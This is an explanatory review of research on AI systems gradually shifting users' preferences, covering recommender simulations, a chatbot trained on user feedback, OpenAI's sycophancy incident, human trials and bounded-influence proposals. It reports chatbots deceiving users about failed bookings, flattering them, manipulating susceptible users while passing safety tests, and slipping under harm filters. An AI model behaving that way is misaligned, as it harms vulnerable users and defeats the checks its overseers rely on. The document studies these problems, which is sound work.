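Without the penalty, the long-run recommender got the most engagement, from items that its users would have found worthless at the start. The penalty cut the gap between current preferences and those under random recommendations from 8.58 to 0.71, removing more than 90% of the unwanted shift by this measure. Some success was unsurprising, because the researchers trained the recommender on the same scores they used to judge it. The penalty also reduced engagement by 30%, which the paper calls slight but a company that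 depends on advertising would probably consider a large loss.

A company couldn't safely train a recommender on the public to find out whether it manipulates people, so the researchers also trained recommenders entirely on the network's simulated people. The penalty still worked, raising the true sum from 3.36 to 15.52. But the network's estimate for the recommender without the penalty was 7.17, when the true sum was 3.36, so it understated the danger. The estimates ranked the recommenders correctly and could help a company choose between them, but an alarm set to trigger at a particular score might not have gone off.

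All of these results come from simulation. The researchers deliberately built a setting in which a system trained for long-run reward would gain by shifting preferences, so they showed that this can happen but did not measure how often it does. Real people's tastes also depend on their beliefs about the world, and the rule by which they choose is unknown. The random baseline was not neutral, because under random recommendations the simulated users drifted towards the opposite pole from the one the trained recommenders favoured. The penalty also applies to every unlisted change, including a taste for opera that someone is glad to have acquired.

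The method does deal with small steps, because neither of its baselines follows the recommender's influence.

### Which self should the system serve?

In the simulation, the researchers could decide that initial preferences and random recommendations were good standards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked whether any standard is right in general. A *reward function* here is a rule that scores everything the AI does by what a person wants. It is influenceable if the AI's actions can change it.

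The paper's main example is Bob, who currently would hate his AI system to show him conspiracy theories. The first showing scores −100 with Bob but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every later showing at +100. The total is therefore zero after two showings and positive from the third, so a system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three rounds ahead. The paper proves a more general version for permanent changes between two sets of preferences. If the best average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change, however low the scores are at first.

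Letting a different version of Bob do the scoring may not fully fix this. The paper compares eight rules and finds a weakness in each.

| Whose scores count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | The system gains by converting him |
| Bob as he is at the end | The system gains even more easily, because his earlier objections count for nothing |
| Bob as he was at the start | The system keeps him in views he might have outgrown |
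| Bob as he would have been without the system | The system cannot help him improve on that, and may still influence him in unwanted ways |
| Bob at each moment, with all influence on his preferences forbidden | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Bob now, with no planning ahead | The system is less useful and can still favour clickbait |
| A version of Bob that somebody has judged to be the right one | Somebody has to make that judgement |
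| Every possible Bob, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the system | In this example, only doing nothing passes |

Serving a person's original wishes can even change the person. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet. An AI assistant serves this ambition by encouraging him until he becomes one, but he then hates the life. The assistant should still keep him writing if it is judged by his original wishes.

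Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. It would protect Bob, because the first showing scores −100. But clickbait pays off immediately and makes users distrust the service only later, so a system that plans only a short way ahead will favour it, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

Choosing a different formula would not be enough to solve this problem. The same numbers could describe a man who dreads swimming lessons and comes to love them, and most people would then want the system to go ahead. The mathematics cannot distinguish him from Bob, just as a control chart cannot distinguish an honest change of mind from a manipulated one. Someone has to judge which influence is legitimate, and anyone proposing to cap an AI system's total influence on a person faces the same problem when choosing a baseline.

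These tiny examples prove only that each rule can fail, not that every AI system will manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people help friends whose wishes change without any theory of which self to serve, so they think AI assistants might reach similarly acceptable compromises. However, a friend doesn't usually gain when the other person becomes easier to please, whereas a system rewarded for satisfying users can.

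### A chatbot trained on thumbs up

The same incentive can arise when developers train a chatbot on its users' approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle.

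Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. The chatbot encouraged users who wanted to do something dangerous, such as taking drugs, and left out the risks when other users were undecided about a harmful act. It told people that a failed booking had gone through. It also became more *sycophantic*, affirming users' views whether or not they were right, and agreed with even the most extreme political opinions.

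In these tests, all the users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore divided the users in the therapy-style conversations into two groups, one that liked being encouraged in harmful wishes and one that preferred honest advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the susceptible group, the trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in them and gave everyone else sensible advice. It relied on cues in each user's background, such as being described as easily convinced. The result also held when the background did not call the person gullible.

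Such a chatbot would look safe if judged by averages. If every conversation with the susceptible 2% goes wrong and all the others are fine, an inspector who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no problem. Standard test questions may be even less likely to reveal the problem, because they may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. When Williams and colleagues ran published tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model.

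Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but made the chatbot look better on the tests. Having another model remove conversations it judged harmful before training often helped. In the booking task, though, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking, which is harder to spot. In the therapy-style and political conversations, it could still become harmful after training only on borderline cases that the filter had let through. Such a filter works like a change threshold, and training can favour whatever falls just below it.

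These experiments are weaker evidence about slow preference shifts. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and many of the simulated users wanted to do the harmful thing before they started talking, so the chatbot mostly identified susceptible users rather than making them susceptible. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and the chatbot became no more harmful. They expect better training methods to make longer manipulation more effective, though nobody had shown this in their setup. Because the users were simulated, only trials with real people can show how much such a chatbot would change anyone.

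### What has happened since

A few months later, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that caused a related problem with real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

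OpenAI's tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thinks that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

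OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. It caught the problem quickly partly because the change was abrupt. If the same change had arrived in 20 small updates, tests that compared each update only with the previous version might have missed it.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) studies models that gradually depart from their intended behaviour as developers keep retraining them. In one experiment, the researchers continuously update a model on feedback from simulated users who give only brief praise or express innocent preferences, such as for clear explanations, and who accept the model's refusals. Williams's susceptible users rewarded harm directly, so this is a harder test of whether approval alone can make a model misbehave.

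Others are using simulated people to make recommenders more engaging. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender on a model that predicts how each user would respond, then compares recommenders by the simulated engagement they get over ten turns. Carroll's approach was similar, but he also used predicted users to look for unwanted shifts. A company with such a simulator could probably add his check with modest extra work. The 2026 paper attributes 48% of the simulator's errors to chance or missing context, so its predictions for any one person would be rough.

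### What field tests of recommenders found

None of this shows that the feeds people use today change what they want. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, some people got recommendations that mostly shared the slant of the video they had just watched, while others got an even mix. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had hardly any effect on their opinions about gun control or the minimum wage.

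The fourth experiment is closer to slow manipulation because it compared videos that became steadily more extreme with videos that stayed equally extreme throughout. The researchers saw only minimal changes in attitude across all four experiments. They also found that YouTube's actual recommendations did not become more extreme from one video to the next.

However, people watched for only 23 minutes on average, and longer studies have found somewhat larger effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers showed 1,256 users of X more or fewer hostile political posts for ten days. This changed how warmly they felt about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

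Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one shifted opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, those who switched were 7.4 percentage points more likely to view the Ukrainian president negatively. Their party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change.

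Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey missed. But if the researchers' explanation is right, earlier studies that switched an algorithm off and found no change don't show that it never had an effect, because removing an influence doesn't undo the changes it has already made to what people choose for themselves.

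One of the researchers told PsyPost (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026) that the effects were small but had appeared after just seven weeks, while people have used such feeds for years. This is a good reason not to be reassured by short studies. If a feed moved people by 0.01 standard deviations a week, the shift would be 0.07 after seven weeks, which the X experiment would more likely than not have missed, and 0.52 after a year.

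Assuming that short-term effects keep growing would be just as wrong. If the average user kept moving 0.12 standard deviations every seven weeks, they would move about 4.5 standard deviations in five years, and almost no one differs from the average by that much. The effect must level off, but a seven-week study can't show where.

The best evidence on this comes from a six-month trial during the 2024 American election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to give 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X either their ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives, most of them designed to reduce hostility between parties. On average, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, compared with a long-term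 rise of 0.6 points a year in the United States.

If the ordinary feeds had been polarising people by 0.01 standard deviations a week and the alternatives had stopped this, the groups would have ended up about 0.26 standard deviations apart, which the trial would easily have detected. Stray and colleagues suspect the effects had already levelled off, because people adapt to changes in a platform over about three months. The trial's result counts against a fast, steady drift in polarisation. It is weaker evidence about feeds in general, because the extension changed feeds only on desktop computers, not on phones, and changing a feed might not undo the effects of years of use.

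An average can also hide a large effect on a few people, as it did with the chatbot. If a feed moved 2% of its users by a full standard deviation and left the rest alone, the average would move by 0.02 standard deviations, less than the smallest effect the six-month trial could detect. Liu and his co-authors say they cannot rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups.

The field tests also don't settle whether reinforcement learning has trained any real recommender to shift users' preferences because doing so increases its reward. They compare feeds, and a feed can change opinions just by showing more posts of one kind. A platform could test whether its recommender shifts preferences by giving a random group of new users a plain feed and comparing them with everyone else for several years. The plain feed would have to start at sign-up, before the algorithm has influenced whom they follow,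 and the platform would have to report results for its most affected users as well as the average.

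## Trials of people who talk with chatbots over days and weeks

In 2026 several research groups published trials in which real people talked with chatbots, in some cases over several weeks. Most of the changes they found were small. Some grew from one session to the next, but these were mostly changes in how people felt about the chatbot.

### Ten mentions in one evening or over ten weeks

Most safety tests examine one conversation at a time. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that this misses harm that only becomes visible over months. In their example, a user's ten mentions of depressive thoughts in a single conversation may reflect curiosity about the subject, but the same ten spread over ten weekly conversations may point to a more serious problem. Both cases contain about the same amount of text, so a system that estimates elapsed time from the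 amount of text cannot distinguish them.

Ten remarks from one evening should also be treated differently from ten weekly ones because remarks from the same evening share a mood and a topic, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If every pair of *n* readings has a correlation of *r*, the readings provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If the correlation is 0.9 within an evening and 0.2 between weeks, the ten remarks from one evening are equivalent to about 1.1 independent readings, and the ten weekly ones to about 3.6.

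A monitor that checks each conversation separately might find one worrying remark in each of ten conversations and never act, like police officers who treat each visit to a violent household as a minor incident. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same difficulty with persuasion that a chatbot spreads across many sessions. Catching it would require records that link a person's conversations, and people tell chatbots things they would not want anyone to keep. As one safeguard, the paper suggests local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before anyone collects it. But the noise would also hide a small drift in any one person, even if the average of a large group could still be measured.

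### Moral ratings two weeks after a five-minute chat

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong for *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Participants rated eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the scenario again. The chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the rating in four of the chats, and talked about something harmless in the other four, such as whether the person preferred dogs or cats.

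The chatbot argued for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if the rating was below 5. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Its instructions were to seek only a "minor adjustment" and never to reveal the direction. Participants didn't know its aim, so this was manipulation rather than open persuasion. Forty-seven of them rated the scenarios again 14 to 16 days later.

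| What the chatbot did | Rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

On a 100-point scale, the immediate shifts would be about 16 points towards strictness and 6 towards leniency. A detector with a 10-point threshold would flag the average shift towards strictness but miss the average shift towards leniency.

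The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and chance tends to do the same, an effect called *regression to the mean*. Someone who rates a scenario 8 today may rate it 7 next week for no particular reason, so a set of unusually high ratings will usually be lower the next time. The control ratings in the table hardly moved, but they mix high and low ratings, whose movements would cancel out.

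Teng and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Right after the chats, only the ratings the chatbot had argued about had changed, so regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the immediate effect. But two weeks later, the control ratings that had started above 5 had also fallen (p = 0.005), even though the chatbot hadn't argued about those scenarios. The researchers conclude that the chatbot's influence lasted, because the ratings it had lowered held steady over the same two weeks.

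That conclusion is too strong. If the control ratings fell while the others did not change, the gap between them shrank. If the matched control ratings fell by half a point in total, for example, only about 0.17 of the leniency group's 0.67-point fall would be due to the chatbot. The researchers don't report the test needed to settle the question, which would compare the full change from first rating to last in both groups. The shift towards strictness is larger and harder to explain away, but it comes from only 26 people.

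The control chats also don't rule out that people saw another side of a scenario just because they spent five minutes thinking about it, whichever way the chatbot leaned. A chatbot that discussed the same scenarios even-handedly would have made a better comparison.

An effect that doesn't fade in two weeks would be unusual. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. Changes in moral ratings may last longer than changes in political opinions. But regression to the mean would also make the effect appear not to fade, by offsetting any persuasion that had worn off.

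Participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants were unaware of the influence. But the researchers did not ask them directly, and someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing a case and still like it.

Such ratings may depend more on how agreeable a chatbot is. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of a chatbot. People found the version that put accuracy ahead of agreement less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but the versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, it gives little reason to expect users to rate a chatbot lower because it is influencing them.

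Calling the changes in Hong Kong a shift in "moral values" may also overstate them. The participants' views on how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved did not change consistently, and a deeper change in moral outlook would probably have affected their answers to both questions.

### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied how sycophancy affects people's relationships. The main trial divided 1,364 American adults into four groups. People in three of the groups each had 12 conversations over three weeks with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, depending on their group. The fourth group used no chatbot. All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions. People chose from 16 topics, most of them about doing something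 unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People normally preferred to take personal problems to close friends and family rather than to the chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (0.19 standard deviations). The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions, scoring 5.51 compared with 5.70 (0.20 standard deviations). Both effects are small. A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the neutral group about 56% of the time.

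The change in where people wanted to seek advice appeared early and persisted through all three weeks. If sycophancy had moved people by small steps, the gap between the groups should have widened each week, but it seems to have levelled off after the early change. We can't tell from the trial how that early change happened, because people had already had about four conversations by the first weekly survey, and the survey before the trial asked about AI chatbots in general, not the one they were about to use.

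A single conversation can have effects about as large as those in the three-week trial. In another of the team's studies, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot and then imagined discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations). The two studies asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that most of the effect takes weeks to build.

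One measure that did grow was how well people felt the chatbot understood them. It rose slightly over the weeks in both the sycophantic and neutral groups, and more steeply in the sycophantic group, even though the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, the sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues think this narrower gap explains much of the fall in social satisfaction. Their analysis is consistent with that, but they didn't randomly assign how understood people felt, so something else may have affected both the gap and satisfaction.

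Friends would have had trouble noticing any of this, because the sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did and enjoyed it only a little less.

The effects also weren't concentrated among people with few friends, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI. In the simulated experiments, by contrast, a chatbot learned to pick out a susceptible 2% of users, but its training had rewarded it for treating people differently. Here the chatbot had the same instructions for everyone.

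Letting people choose their chatbot's style might not protect them. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

The comparison with a neutral chatbot may overstate how much small adjustments would improve or worsen ordinary products. Ordinary chatbots already lean towards agreement, so the researchers ran the neutral chatbot's replies through the model a second time to remove approving language. In Naveed and Fain's tests on one set of questions, a chatbot with no special instructions agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the version that put accuracy first and 89.5% for the most sycophantic one.

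The surveys ended with the trial, so it is unknown whether people's wish to seek advice from the chatbot lasted long enough to count as a preference shift.

### Closeness that rises with every session

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found a clearer case of gradual change. In it, 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. One version of the chatbot had no information about them, another had access to their earlier conversations, and a third had a summary of a long questionnaire they had completed beforehand.

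The researchers expected that giving the chatbot personal information about people might make them feel closer to it. This made no detectable difference, but closeness rose in all three groups. The table gives the average change in the group whose chatbot had no personal information about them.

| What people reported | Change per session | Change from day 1 to day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | +0.60 |
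| The chatbot's competence | +0.14 | +0.56 |
| The chatbot's usefulness | +0.14 | +0.56 |
| Depth and intimacy of the conversation | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| Willingness to take its advice | +0.08 | +0.32 |
| Appropriateness of its replies | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The researchers fitted straight lines to the data, so the figures can't show whether every step was the same size. Closeness may have risen quickly and then slowed.

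Each session's rise in closeness was about 0.19 times the ordinary scatter in one person's answers. (The 0.19 in the sycophancy trial is not comparable, because it measured a difference between groups against the variation between people.) This drift is almost twice as fast as the one in the control-chart example, but Page's cumulative rule, with the same settings, would still need about ten sessions after the first to raise an alarm about one person, and the trial stopped after four. Averaging over hundreds of people revealed a trend that nobody could have detected reliably in an individual.

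Growing closer to a chatbot may be harmless, since people also warm to a new dentist. Changes in what people consider acceptable are closer to a preference shift. After the five days, participants found it more acceptable to tell AI systems intimate things (up 0.74 points) and to seek friendship from chatbots (up 0.47). But all the participants used a chatbot, so the trial can't separate its influence from the effect of answering the same questions twice or of thinking about relationships for a week.

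Akbulut and colleagues also report that people became less comfortable asking other people for advice, except in the group whose chatbot had the questionnaire summary. They guess that a chatbot drawing on a file of facts feels more like a machine and is therefore less likely to replace a friend. But the difference between this group and the group whose chatbot had no personal information was statistically reliable for asking experts and not quite reliable for asking friends.

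The trial is another example of people misjudging their own behaviour. The number of personal details in people's messages rose faster if their chatbot remembered them, by about 0.25 per session compared with 0.16 if it had no information about them. But the groups gave similar answers when asked how much they had disclosed. This result is exploratory and needs repeating, but a user who wants to know whether they are telling a chatbot more than they used to would probably do better to reread the old conversations.

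Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 108 dropped out before the end. The published figures cover only those who finished, who may have come to like the chatbot more than those who left did.

### Four weekly debates on the same topic

The trials so far asked people mainly about advice and relationships. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations about public questions. Each of 770 Italian adults debated one topic (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths) in four weekly sessions with the same chatbot, a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Mistral. After each session, people rated from 1 to 100 how firmly they held their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views.

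In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) report that people who began with strong convictions mostly kept them. When the researchers sorted the ratings into five levels, people tended to stay at the same level or move to a neighbouring one. People who trusted AI more were more likely to say that the chatbot had changed their minds.

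Persuasion by small steps could produce moves to neighbouring levels, but so could ordinary variation in people's answers. The median change between sessions, across the various ratings, was about 10 points, so an abrupt-shift detector with a threshold of 10 points would have gone off about half the time. That variation would hide a real drift of two points a week in any one person's ratings. Averages over 770 people might reveal the drift, but the study couldn't show what had caused it because it had no comparison group that talked to a human or to no one.

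The title's claim that chatbots can persuade "only" susceptible people goes further than the evidence. Someone who trusts AI may be more likely to say that it changed their mind, whether or not it did. The chatbots also had hidden instructions to point out fallacies and keep to the subject, but none to win people over, and cards on the screen encouraged people to challenge the chatbots. Only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered completed everything and passed the quality checks, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested or stubborn.

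The conviction rating is also weak because it relies on people remembering their initial arguments. The students in Goethals and Reckman's busing experiment remembered their old views as close to their new ones, so people in Italy who had changed their minds might have sincerely reported firm convictions. The dataset contains a better record, because each person had to write at least 50 words about the topic at the start of every session. To measure drift without relying on memory, researchers could give judges these texts in random order, without dates, and ask them to rate the opinion in each one.

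### Conversations outside the laboratory

People in a trial know that researchers are watching and talk on a set schedule, whereas company logs record conversations that people start for their own reasons. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a privacy-preserving system to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

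The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a person's picture of reality, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on their values. They call this *disempowerment potential* rather than disempowerment because a transcript seldom shows what the person really valued. Severe potential to distort a person's picture of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Rates were much higher in some areas of life. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind.

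Conversations that distorted reality mostly escalated. A user would voice a suspicion, the chatbot would confirm it, and the user would then suspect something larger. In some of the worst cases, a worry about a colleague or a technical glitch grew into a belief in coordinated surveillance. People who asked the chatbot for moral verdicts or let it make their decisions usually kept asking for the same kind of help, without handing over more over time. This is evidence that some forms of reliance on a chatbot don't grow by themselves.

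The chatbot's most common contribution to a distorted picture of reality was agreement, and it seldom had to invent facts. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how agreement can mislead even someone who reasons well. Suppose a woman starts with evidence *d*₀ and tells a chatbot her favourite explanation, *h*\*. The chatbot replies with an example, *d*₁. She updates her belief in each possible explanation *h* by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence:

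*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

Her new confidence in *h* is proportional to her old confidence multiplied by how likely the example would be if *h* were true. This works if the example comes from the world. But a sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit *h*\*, and she treats them as independent evidence for *h*\*.

For instance, a user might tell a chatbot that her manager dislikes her when she thinks there is a 50% chance of it. Each example the chatbot offers would be twice as likely if she were right, so each one doubles the odds. Her confidence rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97% over five examples. If she had begun by saying that her manager liked her, the same chatbot could have made her 97% sure of that. On average, people who talk to such a chatbot come no closer to the truth, but each becomes surer of whatever they said first.

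Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to guess the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Among people who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it. When an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 chose the examples, 5.9% did, and that chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. The game had three rounds and took most people about five minutes, so it can't show how such confidence develops over weeks, or how it develops when people care more about the question than they do about a number puzzle, such as whether their family is plotting against them.

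Some of the harm in the Claude logs had clearly already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% they found signs that people had acted against their own values. People who sent messages the chatbot had written often regretted it and complained that the words weren't theirs. Those who had adopted false beliefs mostly went on believing them, and some thanked the chatbot. A company that relied on complaints would therefore hear from people with regrets but miss many of those whose beliefs had changed. Approval ratings would mislead it, since users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to others.

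For privacy reasons, the researchers could not follow a person from one conversation to the next. If a chatbot moved someone slightly in each of 40 conversations, the system would probably have recorded 40 mild cases or none. The low rate of severe cases therefore suggests that sudden harm within one conversation is rare, but it is little evidence about slow change.

Moore and colleagues' *Characterizing delusional spirals through human-LLM chat logs* (2026) studies the most serious cases directly. Mitchell and colleagues cite it, among other works, as evidence that chatbots can reinforce delusions and worsen mental health problems. Researchers can use such logs to trace how a delusion develops from message to message, but not to determine how common these spirals are or whether the person would have become ill anyway. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that the accumulated text of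 a conversation is enough by itself to make a chatbot give delusional replies.

### Testing small steps against one large step

None of this research has tested whether small steps move people further than one large step. Each trial gave people much the same treatment repeatedly, or gave it only once. The sycophantic chatbot was as agreeable in the first session as in the twelfth, and the Hong Kong trial allowed five minutes with the chatbot per scenario. Any gradual change therefore came from how people responded to repetition. The closest test is probably the experiment on a copy of YouTube, which compared increasingly extreme videos with equally extreme ones, but people watched those in one short sitting.

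A direct test would need three groups discussing the same harmless subject, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. One group's chatbot would argue for a position from the start, another's would reach the same position gradually over several weeks, and the third's would stay neutral. Researchers would record everyone's views before the trial, weekly during it, and a month after the last session. They would also ask participants, and a friend of each, whether they had noticed any change.

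Each group would need about 400 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. Three groups would need about 1,200 people, fewer than the 1,400 recruited for the sycophancy trial.

The bounded-confidence model predicts that the gradual group would move further, because it assumes people ignore views too far from their own. In the older model, people give some weight to every view, so small steps have no such advantage. If both groups moved equally far, small steps would matter mainly because friends and detectors are more likely to miss them, and better records would be the obvious defence. If the gradual group moved further, records would still help, but there would also be a reason to limit how far a chatbot may move someone in total.

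## Proposals to cap an AI system's total influence on a person

A limit on how far a chatbot may shift what someone wants has to specify a starting point and a maximum distance from it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) express such a limit as a mathematical rule they call *bounded influence*. They argue that any AI system will change what its long-term users want, and that designers should govern this influence because they cannot eliminate it.

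Bounded influence is one of five proposed constraints on an AI system, and weaknesses in two of the others show why it is needed. One requires that the person, looking back at the end, still approve of how things went, but Scott Alexander's Gandhi would approve after any number of pills. Another forbids the system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate, but people can be manipulated using only true facts. Protection against slow manipulation therefore depends mostly on bounded influence.

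### How bounded influence works

The rule compares two courses that a person's preferences might take. In one, the AI system follows its actual policy, π, which determines what it does in each situation. In the other, it follows a *reference policy*, π₀, that somebody has chosen for comparison. If θₜ stands for the person's preferences at step *t*, the gap between the two courses is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[θₜ] under π, E[θₜ] under π₀).

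E means the average over all the ways things could turn out, and *d* is a measure of distance. An AI system may use a policy only if it satisfies both of these limits:

Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*.

Here δ is the limit on the gap, *T* is the last step and *B* is a budget for the sum of all the gaps.

The reference policy provides a counterfactual baseline. Changes that would have happened anyway occur under both the reference policy and the AI system's policy, so they cancel out when the two are compared. The baseline also doesn't shift as the system influences someone, so the system gains nothing by changing them slowly.

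### A speed limit that caps the distance

Kanwal and Tran's formula uses δ to cap the total distance, because Δ(*t*) is the whole gap at step *t*, including everything that built up earlier. However, they describe δ as a cap on the speed of change, meaning the largest shift allowed in a single step.

Suppose the gap grows by 0.01 a step for 100 steps. It ends at 1.0, and the gaps at all 100 steps add up to 50.5. A true speed limit of 0.02 per step would never stop this, because each step adds only 0.01. The formula as written, with δ at 0.02, stops it at step 3, when the gap reaches 0.03. The table compares this path with four others.

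| Path over 100 steps | Largest change in one step | Final gap | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 0.01 a step | 0.01 | 1.0 | 50.5 |
| Stays at 0 for 50 steps, then grows by 0.02 a step | 0.02 | 1.0 | 25.5 |
| Jumps to 1.0 at step 1 and stays there | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Stays at 0, then jumps to 1.0 at step 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Grows to 0.02 by step 2 and stays there | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 |

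A speed limit of 0.02 would allow the first, second and last paths, while the formula allows only the last. The formula therefore protects better against small steps, and a designer who followed the description instead would build an abrupt-shift detector. A careful version of the rule would keep the cap on the gap and add a limit on how much the gap may change in one step.

If the only other safeguard is a speed limit, the budget would have to prevent slow manipulation. But the budget counts how long a gap lasts as well as how large it is, so the same change uses less of it when made near the end. The second path in the table moves the person as far as the first but uses about half as much of the budget. The sum also depends on how finely the designer divides time. If the same steady growth took 200 steps of 0.005, the gaps would add up to 100.5 instead of 50.5.

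With the gap capped at 0.02, the total over 100 steps cannot exceed 2.0, so a larger budget has no effect. Under a smaller budget, the system could keep someone at the maximum gap for only part of the period.

Both limits apply within a chosen period, and the rule doesn't specify what happens when that period ends. If a company starts a new comparison every year from whatever the person wants by then, the limit allows the same shift again each time, as happens when a monitor resets its fixed baseline. To prevent this, the company would have to keep extending its original estimate of what the person would have wanted without the system, and that estimate would become less reliable every year.

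### Measuring what nobody can observe

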